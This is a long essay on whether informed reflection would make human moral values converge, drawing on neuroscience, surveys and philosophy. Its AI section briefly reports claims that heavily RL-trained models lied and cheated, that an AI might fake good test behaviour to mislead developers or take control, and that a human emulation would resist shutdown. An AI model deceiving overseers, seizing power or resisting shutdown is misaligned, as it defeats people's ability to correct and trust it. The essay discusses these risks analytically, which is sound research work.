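The patients judged much as the two comparison groups did on dilemmas that involve no direct personal harm and on those where nearly everyone gives the same answer. On hard cases in which someone must personally harm one person to save several, the patients approved of the harm considerably more often than either group. In one such case, people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it.

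People whose brain damage had impaired their emotional reactions still knew ordinary moral rules and could reason normally, so the damage mattered most where rules conflicted. Unfamiliar cases are likely to produce such conflicts. A mind could therefore pass every test on familiar moral questions and still extend its values differently to new ones because it lacked a normal emotional reaction.

Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel questioned this interpretation in 2008, objecting that many of the dilemmas didn't set a moral rule against the greater good, so approval need not show a preference for saving the most lives. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of a sum of money, although refusing left them with nothing. Someone acting on calculation alone would have taken the money, so the damage apparently doesn't just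 remove emotion from patients' decisions. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues reported that such patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than other people did. This suggests that the patients have difficulty reacting to intentions, which matter a great deal in most moral judgements.

The judgements of Koenigs's patients also stayed within the normal human range after the damage. In most studies a clear majority of healthy people judge it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but a substantial minority approve, and in the 42-country trolley study about half of the players did. Damage in adulthood seems to have shifted the patients towards approval, an answer that many healthy people already give.

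Damage in childhood may have worse effects. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged while they were growing up with patients who had similar damage from adulthood. The early-damage patients were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while the adult-damage patients rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did. Plausibly, people need this region to learn to care about others but can keep much of what they have learned if the region is damaged later. These injuries are rare and the groups were small. Childhood brain damage can also disrupt schooling and family life, which may account for part of the difference.

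Taber-Thomas's team found a similar self-serving pattern in people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial behaviour. Psychologists once thought that psychopaths could not tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, but later studies cast doubt on this. James Blair reported the original finding in 1995 after comparing ten psychopathic offenders with ten others. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prison inmates a task that made it harder to hide ignorance by calling everything wrong. Inmates with high overall psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of wrong about as well as the other inmates did. A 2018 review by Julia Marshall and colleagues, which combined many studies, found only a small relationship between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement.

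Most psychopaths evidently know what other people consider wrong, so they more likely lack the motive to act on that knowledge. They are still an imperfect test of what the architecture contributes. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and no one has traced it to the absence of any single part of the brain. Clinicians also diagnose it partly from callous and antisocial behaviour, so the fact that psychopaths behave callously is not an independent finding.

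Even the clearest lesion study could show only that people need a particular brain region to make acceptable moral judgements. An AI might reach judgements that humans find acceptable in some other way, just as aircraft fly without the feathers that birds need. To assess that possibility, we need to know what the region does in humans.

### Innate drives or learning?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, argues that human kindness requires innate social drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system, meaning that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. Genes determine what is rewarding in the first place, mainly through the hypothalamus and brainstem. They make eating rewarding when someone is hungry, and Byrnes thinks they also provide the beginnings of compassion and a wish to follow norms. He compares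 this part of the genetic instructions to dozens or hundreds of lines of computer code, though nobody yet knows what the code would be.

He illustrates what the drives add with the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives can learn that queuing leads to ice cream and work out what Ahmed wants and believes. None of this gives her a reason to care whether Ahmed gets any, or to wait her turn if she can safely push in. Most people pick up motives along with such facts. They feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, and they want to fit in. Imitation also depends on motives, since people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

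If Byrnes is right, culture can't give values to a mind with no interest in other people. The studies of psychopathy fit this fairly well, because they suggest that people can know the rules without caring about them. His own evidence is weaker. He claims that attempts to teach psychopaths empathy have merely made them better at faking it, and cites a passage from a journalist's book.

His account also helps explain how people with the same drives can disagree about a new case. Reward comes only after an event, so the brain judges a plan in advance using a learned estimate of how good the result will be. Two people's estimates can match for everything they have experienced and still differ for something new. Experience normally corrects the estimates, which may be part of what happened with IVF. But Byrnes points out that the correction comes too late when an action is irreversible. It may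 never come if people deliberately avoid an experience, as they do when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Both problems apply to uploading, since Marta's father can't try it and then return to his old brain, and Ivo may not want to become someone who is used to uploads. The siblings could therefore have identical drives and never have the experience that would bring their estimates together.

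Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives learning a larger role. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences that affect decisions in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Many such events build an influence, or "shard", that favours friendship in similar situations. If values depend on context in this way, Ivo's answer to the clinic may depend on whether its offer reminds him more of a hospital or of a funeral.

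Defenders of shard theory also doubt that genes could specify many values directly. Each child's brain learns its own concept of death, and the genome can't specify where in the brain that concept will end up, so it can't easily attach fear to the thought of death, let alone disapproval to the thought of uploading. Genes could still make political opinions heritable by altering how a brain learns. But innate drives don't need to recognise sophisticated concepts. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts rely on quite simple detectors, such as one that responds to sounds resembling a human voice, and that these don't need to be very accurate.

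Shard theory itself depends on innate rewards, because a friend's smile, or something earlier that made smiles matter, had to be rewarding before learning could build on it. The dispute with Byrnes is therefore mostly about how much detail the innate drives supply. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* objects instead that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less local. For example, someone who adopts a general principle can start to object to things that never brought her reward or punishment. A theory of value extrapolation has to account for this, because people often answer new questions by applying a principle.

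Language may contribute more than either theory suggests. Once people have enough food and safety, basic rewards give them little guidance about how to live, and they can rely on what their culture has taught them. They learn largely from how people talk what words like "loyal" and "unnatural" mean and which ideas go with them. If Ivo's church often mentions uploading alongside pride and the denial of death, he may come to dislike the idea without hearing any argument against it. This would explain why people's values can change through conversation alone, and why their opinions on logically unrelated issues, such as taxes and abortion, tend to go together.

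Yet a child can learn what their culture approves of without wanting to do it. A child who picks up the word "should" needs some reason to care about it, and the desire for approval is an obvious candidate. Even an account that traces most human values to language therefore seems to need at least one social drive. Human brains presumably need some such drives to acquire moral values, but the drives could be few and simple, with learning supplying nearly everything Marta and Ivo disagree about. A direct test would require raising people with different innate drives in the same culture, and nobody has done this.

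Language models come closest to such a test, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and have no hypothalamus. Byrnes acknowledged in 2025 that they generally seemed nice, but he doesn't regard this as a counterexample. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce the text a person would probably have written next, so it can copy kind behaviour without a motive to be kind. Brains have no such direct route from observing behaviour to producing it. Byrnes expects more powerful AI to learn mainly by reinforcement, as brains do, and to be ruthless unless programmers discover how to write suitable social drives. He cited reports that models with more reinforcement training lied and cheated more. His explanation still implies that a mind without a human brain architecture can behave decently in many situations, at least while it mostly imitates people.

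### How human-like does a safe AI have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this question in an essay about the fear that AIs will have motives too alien to be safe. He calls motivations human-like if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motivations. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have human-like motivations if its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

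Carlsmith argues that an AI's concepts need not match human ones exactly if its job is to follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation where that difference leads to disaster. Humans already live with such differences. Bob and Sally may disagree about what honesty requires in bizarre hypothetical cases, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not assume that Bob would lie in it.

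How precise an AI's concept needs to be depends on how the AI uses it. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise nearly every photograph of one. The oddities would matter much more if it had to produce the most cat-like image possible, because it would search for whatever best fitted its own concept. Carlsmith thinks that refusing forbidden actions is more like recognising cats, while reshaping the long-term future to fit one's values is more like producing the most cat-like image. In the second case, he accepts for the sake of argument that small errors could be disastrous, a claim known as value fragility.

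This weakens the case that only a human architecture could be safe, but Carlsmith points out limits to the argument. An AI that is unwilling to lie but pursues some ambitious goal may find a way to take control without lying. Alien concepts also make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. And an AI that behaves well in tests may be doing so to mislead its developers, which is not a problem with programs that recognise cats. Carlsmith thinks moderately capable AIs with strange motives might be safe enough to help with safety research, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans.

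Byrnes is more pessimistic, mainly because he expects future AIs to learn differently. But he also believes that programmers will be able to choose an AI's innate drives, and that an AI could care about how it acts as well as about the results, much as a person sincerely wants to be a good friend. If he is right, safety may require only a small part of the human architecture. Engineers could in principle build that part into an AI without copying the rest of the brain, but they would first have to understand it. An emulation would include the drives even if nobody understood them.

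A faithful emulation of Marta would also include human traits that Carlsmith does not want in an AI. He hopes for systems that let people shut them down or change their values, and he notes that humans generally resist both, since for a human they amount to death and brainwashing. The emulation would share Marta's ordinary ideas of honesty and kindness, but it would probably also object to being switched off.

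## Do better information and reflection remove the disagreement?

Premise 3 is that people who know the same facts often still judge new cases differently. Its critics think that in most moral disagreements, both sides share the same deepest values, and at least one side has made a mistake that better information or longer thought would correct.

### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) answers an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Yudkowsky holds, roughly, that when Bob calls abortion wrong, he is talking about what his own moral standards prohibit. Chappell objected that Sally, whose standards permit abortion, would then have nothing to dispute, since she could agree that Bob's standards prohibit it.

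Yudkowsky replies that Bob may not know what his own standards prohibit. He thinks of a person's morality as a compact set of instructions rather than a finished list of verdicts, and instructions can have consequences that nobody has foreseen. He compares it to a computer program with only six internal states that prints a row of ones before it stops. The number of ones has 1,440 digits, which nobody would guess from reading the program. He then lists ways in which Bob could be wrong about abortion by his own standards:

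- Bob may have a fact wrong, such as believing that fetuses are aware of the world outside the womb. Correcting this would change only his instrumental values.
- He may have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness. If he understood it better, he would state different rules about which beings matter for their own sake, so the terminal values he professes would change too.
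- He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a reason for anything, while it still tips the balance, unnoticed, when he weighs up abortion.
- He may believe that God's word determines what is right and that the Bible prohibits abortion. Yudkowsky considers this a mistake about what morality is, and expects it to produce many further mistakes.

Yudkowsky also imagines how Bob and Sally would argue if they were unusually sophisticated. Each believes most people would adopt their view if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. If they are right to think they share a standard, at least one of them is mistaken about abortion. But neither can fully inspect their own standards, so these might differ without their knowing it, and then both would be wrong to think they were arguing about the same thing. Yudkowsky advises against saying that other humans have different standards,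 and would reserve that claim for something like an AI that wants only paperclips. He thinks even a psychopath shares our standards if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about people.

The list is a good account of how honest people misjudge their own values, but Bob's upbringing counts as a source of error for him only because he has disowned it. Ivo joined his church as an adult and may be glad that it shapes his judgement. If Marta thinks the church has distorted his judgement and Ivo thinks it has educated him, both could correct everything they regard as an error and still disagree.

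Chappell replied that some people can't be argued out of a view. He would still call a stubborn Bob mistaken, because he thinks morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents. But he doubted that giving Bob facts and arguments would always lead him to accept those standards. If Chappell is right, some disagreements will last even when one side is mistaken.

Another commenter avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or experiments on animal behaviour could ever lead meat-eaters to agree. One reader answered that he already accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. He may still have made an error. To find out, someone has to name the likely errors in advance and see whether people agree once those errors are corrected.

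### Disagreements that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such a case among the Hopi of Arizona. *Hopi Ethics* (1954) describes how Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them roughly. The birds seldom lived long, but an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt expected most white Americans to find this cruel, so he asked what the Hopi believed about animals. If they had thought that birds felt no pain, or that suffering animals were rewarded in an afterlife, the two peoples might have shared a value and differed only over facts. He found no such belief. If anything, the Hopi considered animals closer to humans than white Americans did, and Brandt concluded that the two peoples probably differed in their basic attitudes.

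The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that an outsider can hardly rule out every hidden difference in how two peoples understand an act. Brandt could ask only about the beliefs he thought of. His comparison also relies on what white Americans said about their own attitudes, although many who would pity the bird ate chickens that had lived no better.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made the search more systematic in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They list explanations that would "defuse" a moral disagreement, meaning it would no longer be a reason to doubt that the question has a right answer. The parties may believe different facts, one of them may have an interest in the outcome or be reasoning badly, or they may hold different background theories. A disagreement is fundamental only if none of these explains it. Marta and Ivo's quarrel might fail this test for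 several reasons, since Marta stands to keep her father if the clinic is right, grief may be impairing their judgement, and Ivo's church has taught him a theory of the soul.

One of their main examples is Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's study of honour and violence in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent letters to employers across the United States from an invented job applicant who admitted to a past crime. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. Southern and western employers answered this letter more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, responses did not differ by region. All the employers who read about the killing had the same account of it, and none had a personal stake in it.

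The employers may still have differed over a more general fact, namely whether men who back down invite further attacks. A southern employer who believed they do would have an instrumental reason for sympathy. Nisbett and Cohen trace the South's code of honour to herding, because a herdsman who let an insult pass could expect thieves to come for his animals. But few of these employers can have kept herds. If the code outlived the danger that once justified it, some people now presumably value honour for its own sake.

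Doris and Plakias wanted to know whether there are moral truths, which is a separate question from whether people will keep disagreeing. Grief or self-interest may explain why Marta and Ivo disagree when they know the same facts, but they still disagree. Only a difference in factual beliefs counts directly against premise 3. The other explanations matter because careful reflection might remove their effects, and whether it does is an empirical question.

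### A test on genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is a better test than uploading, since people can already buy it and scientists have studied its safety for decades. In 2015, the Pew Research Center reported that 37 per cent of American adults thought it safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of the members of a large scientific association. Much of the public's opposition could therefore rest on a factual mistake.

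Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, argued that most opposition to such food does not depend on its risks and benefits. Of the 803 Americans who gave usable answers to their 2013 survey, 64 per cent opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Among these opponents, 71 per cent agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called these people absolutists. Absolutists felt more disgust than other opponents at the thought of someone eating a modified tomato, and were more easily disgusted in general.

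Many readers took this to mean that no evidence would change opponents' minds. A blog post, *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016), pointed out that the researchers had not investigated this. The statement mentions benefits and risks, and someone could agree with it and still be willing to learn what those benefits and risks are. But the statement is more useful for premise 3 than one about evidence would have been. Anyone who agrees with it literally would object to the technology even if the facts favoured it, as we would expect if the disagreement were about terminal values.

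People probably don't take the statement literally. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2020), Edward Royzman and colleagues report five studies of how people understand it. Most of the supposed absolutists had misunderstood the statement, could not give a valid answer, or both. When the researchers clarified it and screened out people who couldn't validly answer, absolutism fell almost to zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, and most were then willing to welcome it. People who believe the food is dangerous may find it hard to suppose otherwise, and may agree with the statement simply to express strong opposition.

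A German survey gives another reason to doubt that people mean absolutist statements literally. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, put three absolutist statements to 484 opponents of modified crops and three mirror-image statements to 152 supporters. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of their statements and supporters with 1.42 of theirs. One of the supporters' statements was that genetic engineering should be allowed however great its risks and however small its benefits. Hardly anyone can want a technology that does great harm and almost no good, so many of the supporters who agreed were probably just expressing approval. Opponents could likewise have been expressing disapproval. The two groups did equally badly on three puzzles where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, so opponents don't seem to be less reflective than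 supporters.

The absolutist answer is common in other countries too. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81 per cent of opponents in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France would prohibit the food whatever its risks and benefits. These opponents were also less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it, so the answer does identify people with stronger feelings. But if the statement misleads people, surveying more people in more countries doesn't solve the problem.

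The researchers also disagree about whether opponents are mainly disgusted or mainly afraid. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argued in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that perceived harm predicts absolutists' judgements far better than disgust does, but Scott's team denied this. In the original data, perceived risk predicted how far people wanted to restrict the food much better than disgust did, with standardised weights of 0.55 and 0.12. Scott et al. reply that disgust may make the food seem risky. If so, a belief that looks like a factual mistake may come partly from disgust, and correcting it could take more than supplying the fact.

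The most direct test is to give people information and see how they respond. In a pilot study of 355 online volunteers, Scott et al. had some read ten arguments for genetically modified food, including its power to prevent blindness in poor countries, before answering. The absolutist answer was given by 29 per cent of those who read the arguments first and 35 per cent of those who answered first. The researchers concluded that the arguments made no reliable difference. But the sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of about 4 percentage points to a fall of about 16, which would be nearly half of the absolute opposition.

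Longer teaching had a clearer effect. The University of Rochester reports that in a five-week study of 231 American undergraduates, those who learned the basic science became more favourable to genetically modified food and more willing to eat it. Moral arguments may also help. In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin claimed that opposition responds specifically to answers to moral objections. If so, even people who say that consequences don't matter are open to reflection.

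On balance, the dispute over modified food supports Yudkowsky more than it supports premise 3. Most opponents seem to object because they think the food is dangerous or useless, and the best-known evidence to the contrary depends on a statement that people misread. Some people still objected when asked to imagine a world where the food was safe, but they may have had different values or may just have found that world unbelievable.

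### What philosophers conclude

If careful thought removes moral disagreement, professional philosophers should disagree less than other people about the questions they study. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers Survey from autumn 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. Most of those invited were in English-speaking countries. Four of the survey's 100 questions concern transhumanist options or a close relative. One of the four is about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which a device could give a person any life they wanted, all of it illusory.

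The last column of the table shows how often two philosophers picked at random would agree, if both had taken a side.

| Question | Answers | Other | Two would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces the brain? | 27.5% survival, 54.2% death | 18.4% | 55% |
| Would you choose immortality? | 44.9% yes, 41.3% no | 13.6% | 50% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | 64.2% yes, 19.5% no | 16.1% | 64% |
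| Would you enter the experience machine? | 13.3% yes, 76.9% no | 9.7% | 75% |

Two philosophers picked at random agree about immortality no more often than two coin tosses match. Some of that result reflects who chose to answer. Bourget and Chalmers asked all respondents the experience machine question, but the other three were among 60 questions that were each assigned to a random sixth of respondents and optional for the rest. Among those assigned the immortality question, the split was still close, with 36.7 per cent saying yes and 44.1 per cent saying no, so people who wanted to live forever were apparently more likely to volunteer an answer.

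Also, not all of these questions are about values. The immortality question is about what philosophers want for themselves, and the polls on life extension showed that people often decline for themselves what they would allow others. The uploading question is only about whether the person survives, and Marta and Ivo could disagree about that while sharing every terminal value. Philosophers who think personal identity depends on psychological continuity were more likely to answer "survival", but the correlation was only 0.36, so that theory accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in answers.

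Genetic engineering is the clearest moral question of the four. As in the public polls, religion is one source of division. Belief in God correlated at −0.38 with finding genetic engineering permissible, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation. Some of the opposition may therefore rest on a factual disagreement about God, in which Yudkowsky and believers would each think the other mistaken. Neither side can dismiss the other as not having thought about the question, since many of those involved have written books on the subject.

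Most philosophers agree on some disputed moral questions. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 82 per cent considered first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent considered capital punishment impermissible. Reflection could explain this agreement, but universities also have many secular liberals who held these opinions before they studied philosophy. In the same survey, 70 per cent said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Most philosophers therefore reject the assumption that full information would compel everyone to agree, at least in matters of belief.

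The survey repeated 30 questions from an earlier survey in 2009, so it also shows how opinion changed over time. None of the four questions in the table was among them, and the closest repeated question was about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere from new matter. In 2020, 35 per cent thought that the traveller survives and 40 per cent that the traveller dies. The question isn't in the lists of the ten largest changes since 2009, so the gap between the two answers can't have changed by more than about six percentage points.

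Among respondents who took part both times, support for most positions changed by less than two points. These are net figures, so many people could have changed their minds in opposite directions, but opinion did not converge on one answer over a decade of professional thought. The largest change in this group was away from agreement. Most philosophers would act in the Switch version of the trolley problem, but the majority for acting over not acting shrank by nearly 12 points.

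### Does expertise make judgements steadier?

Philosophers might disagree less if their judgements were free of accidental influences. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested one such influence, the order in which people read moral scenarios, on professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. Order should not matter, but it changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. For example, people who have just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley tend to judge flipping a switch to divert the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would.

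The order of the examples also affected what philosophers said afterwards about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. They apparently adjusted the principle to fit the judgements they had just made. If principles come from recent judgements in this way, then when a philosopher applies hers to uploading, her answer may depend partly on which examples she saw first.

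In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would protect people from these effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. They also added a choice between medical programmes, described either by how many people would live or by how many would die. Philosophers remained as susceptible as other participants, and waiting made no difference. Philosophers who were experts on the issue, or who reported having held a stable opinion on it beforehand, were no less susceptible.

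These results support Yudkowsky's claim that Bob can be wrong about his own morality, because nobody thinks the order of two examples is a reason for or against abortion. They don't support his claim that reflection would correct such mistakes, because the people with the most practice in moral reflection made them as often as anyone else. Philosophers might still do better than they did in an online questionnaire if they spent weeks on a question and argued about it with colleagues.

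### What discussion and reasoning skill do

Schwitzgebel and other colleagues later found that a class discussion can change moral opinions. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), they assigned more than 1,000 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or an unrelated topic. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The meat discussion group also bought somewhat less meat on campus.

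The class changed minds but left the students more evenly divided. At 29 per cent support, two students chosen at random would agree about 59 per cent of the time, compared with only 51 per cent of the time at 43 per cent support. Professional philosophers are divided too. In the PhilPapers Survey, 48 per cent accepted eating meat in ordinary circumstances and 45 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in normative ethics, who study how people should act, 49 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

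Long discussions among ordinary citizens can bring political opponents closer. In September 2019, a project called America in One Room brought a cross-section of the electorate, more than 500 registered voters, to Texas for a long weekend. They read briefings that both sides had checked, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group who stayed at home. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats ended closer together, and they also disliked each other less. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40.

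That is a remarkable change for four days, but it replaced near-agreement among Republicans with an almost even split. The gap between two parties' averages can shrink while individuals disagree as much as before. The proposals were also mostly policies, and a voter could drop one because she learned it would cost more or achieve less than she thought, without changing her terminal values. The weekend is therefore good evidence that balanced information removes some disagreement, but weak evidence about any underlying disagreement in terminal values.

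Information can remove disagreement only if people on both sides take it in. Dan Kahan and colleagues suspected that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend what their political group believes. They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream were less likely to improve (75 per cent did, compared with 84 per cent of the others), but a hasty reader sees the 223 and decides that the cream works. Other participants got the same numbers, presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime.

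People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives with strong numerical skills were further apart than those with weak ones. Kahan's team published the full study in 2017, and it became well known as evidence that reasoning skill polarises people.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, casts doubt on the earlier finding that the two are linked. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had already suggested another explanation for the original pattern. Skilled reasoners may compare new claims more carefully with what they already believe, and liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about guns. Someone who has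 read ten studies showing that a policy works, for example, has good reason to look closely at one that finds it doesn't.

The later studies remove a reason for pessimism, but they don't show that skill leads people to agree. If Tappin and his colleagues are right, two careful people with different starting beliefs can look at the same evidence, reason well and still disagree for a long time. Marta, who works in a hospital, and Ivo, who hears about uploading in church, would start with different beliefs when they read any brochure from the clinic.

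### How much thought would be enough?

The people in these studies reflected for anywhere from a few seconds to a career. Those who expect humanity to agree eventually are imagining people who know every relevant fact, have heard every good argument, and never get tired, vain or short of time. Philosophers are still far from that ideal, because few of them can have spent more than a few days thinking about uploading, and they have the same moods, loyalties and limited memories as everyone else. No survey of them can show that a disagreement would survive reflection under those ideal conditions.

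These results don't show disagreement shrinking steadily as people go from a first reaction to a weekend's discussion to a lifetime's study. If they did, we could reasonably expect more thought to shrink it further. Philosophers mostly agree about the experience machine and abortion, but they are evenly divided on immortality and eating meat. The studies also measured different people on different questions, so differences between their results may have little to do with how long anyone thought.

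An even split can also occur while reflection is still changing people's minds, because support for a new opinion has to pass through 50 per cent as it replaces an old one. Support for IVF presumably did so between 1969 and 1978, and the students who discussed meat may have been partway through a similar change. Younger philosophers are more likely to favour veganism, with a correlation of 0.27 between year of birth and that answer. One would expect this if the arguments against eating animals were slowly persuading people, but also if veganism were fashionable among people born in the 1980s. A survey from a single year isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

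## Would people converge if they could reflect without limit?

The dispute about where unlimited reflection would lead has to rest on argument. Optimists think reason, or something in human nature, would lead people who start with different values to converge on the same ones. Pessimists think people could reason perfectly and still end up with very different values.

### What humanity would want

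Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for would not get him what he wants. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further together with other people.

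The wish to be a better person matters when someone's motives conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, his decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Three quantities show how far an AI could rely on such a forecast:

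- **Spread** is unpredictability. Ivo's eventual opinion of uploading might depend on which of two friends he happens to talk to first.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Ivo might regret refusing the clinic's offer if he refused it, and regret accepting it if he accepted.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the forecast wish to the person now. At a short distance, Ivo would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

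The AI would act where many people's volitions agree strongly and clearly. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Before he finished the paper, he had demoted these rules to options that humanity might later choose for itself.

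He gives several reasons to expect some agreement. More knowledge and thought should correct mistakes like Bob's about abortion, and people would give less weight to impulses they would rather not have. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, while goodwill adds up. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and each group wants to prosper and wants the other to suffer, while ten outsiders want both to prosper. Each group then has 110 people who want it to prosper and 100 who want it to suffer, so the total favours both. But if half of humanity would permit uploading and the other half would forbid it, their wishes cancel out and the AI has nothing to act on.

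Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop instead of forcing an answer. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find. His proposal therefore needs much less than complete convergence. He imagined an AI that was 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some emergency measure, even though it could not predict any particular person's decision. Even a coherent answer might not reassure Ivo, because Yudkowsky suggested that a later humanity might accept things that would horrify people today, such as uploading everyone whether they like it or not.

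### Philosophers who expect agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the bolder claim that a person has a reason to do something only if every fully rational agent would want it done in that person's circumstances. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, identifies two claims in the book. The first is that there can be truths about reasons only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires, and the second is that we can have some confidence that they would. The second claim matters because, if the first is true, nobody would have a reason to do anything without convergence.

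Smith's confidence in convergence came partly from history. Slavery, workers' rights and women's rights once divided people as deeply as abortion does now, and argument helped end those disputes. But these were agreements among humans, who have a great deal in common, and his theory needs agreement among all possible rational agents. Sobel argues that Smith did not adequately justify expecting convergence in either group.

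*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* revives the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own organisation. If he can be fully rational and still not want to spare them, Smith's account implies that there are no moral facts, because it requires all fully rational people to agree. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman denies that morality needs such unanimity. People can be wholly committed to their values without expecting every rational agent to share them. Someone who values kindness need not give it up because a Dalek, one of the murderous aliens in *Doctor Who*, would be unmoved by it.

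Smith has since revised part of his theory. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book gave the wrong answer to the question of how reasoning can criticise what people want for its own sake, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. On this newer approach, an ideal agent must have certain desires, such as wanting to help others learn about the world and achieve their own ends. Marta and Ivo may both want this for their father already, but such a general desire doesn't settle their disagreement about whether the scan would help him or kill him.

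In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He supported this by arguing that three rival traditions of moral theory, each in its best form, lead to the same principles, like climbers going up different sides of one mountain. His claim leaves open whether people would also share desires. It is hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a lasting disagreement on some hidden distortion.

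### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit also invented the best-known test of whether what people care about can be irrational. He describes a man who cares about future pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day, though he suffers like anyone else when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit thought him irrational. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* likewise argues that if he were fully rational, he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

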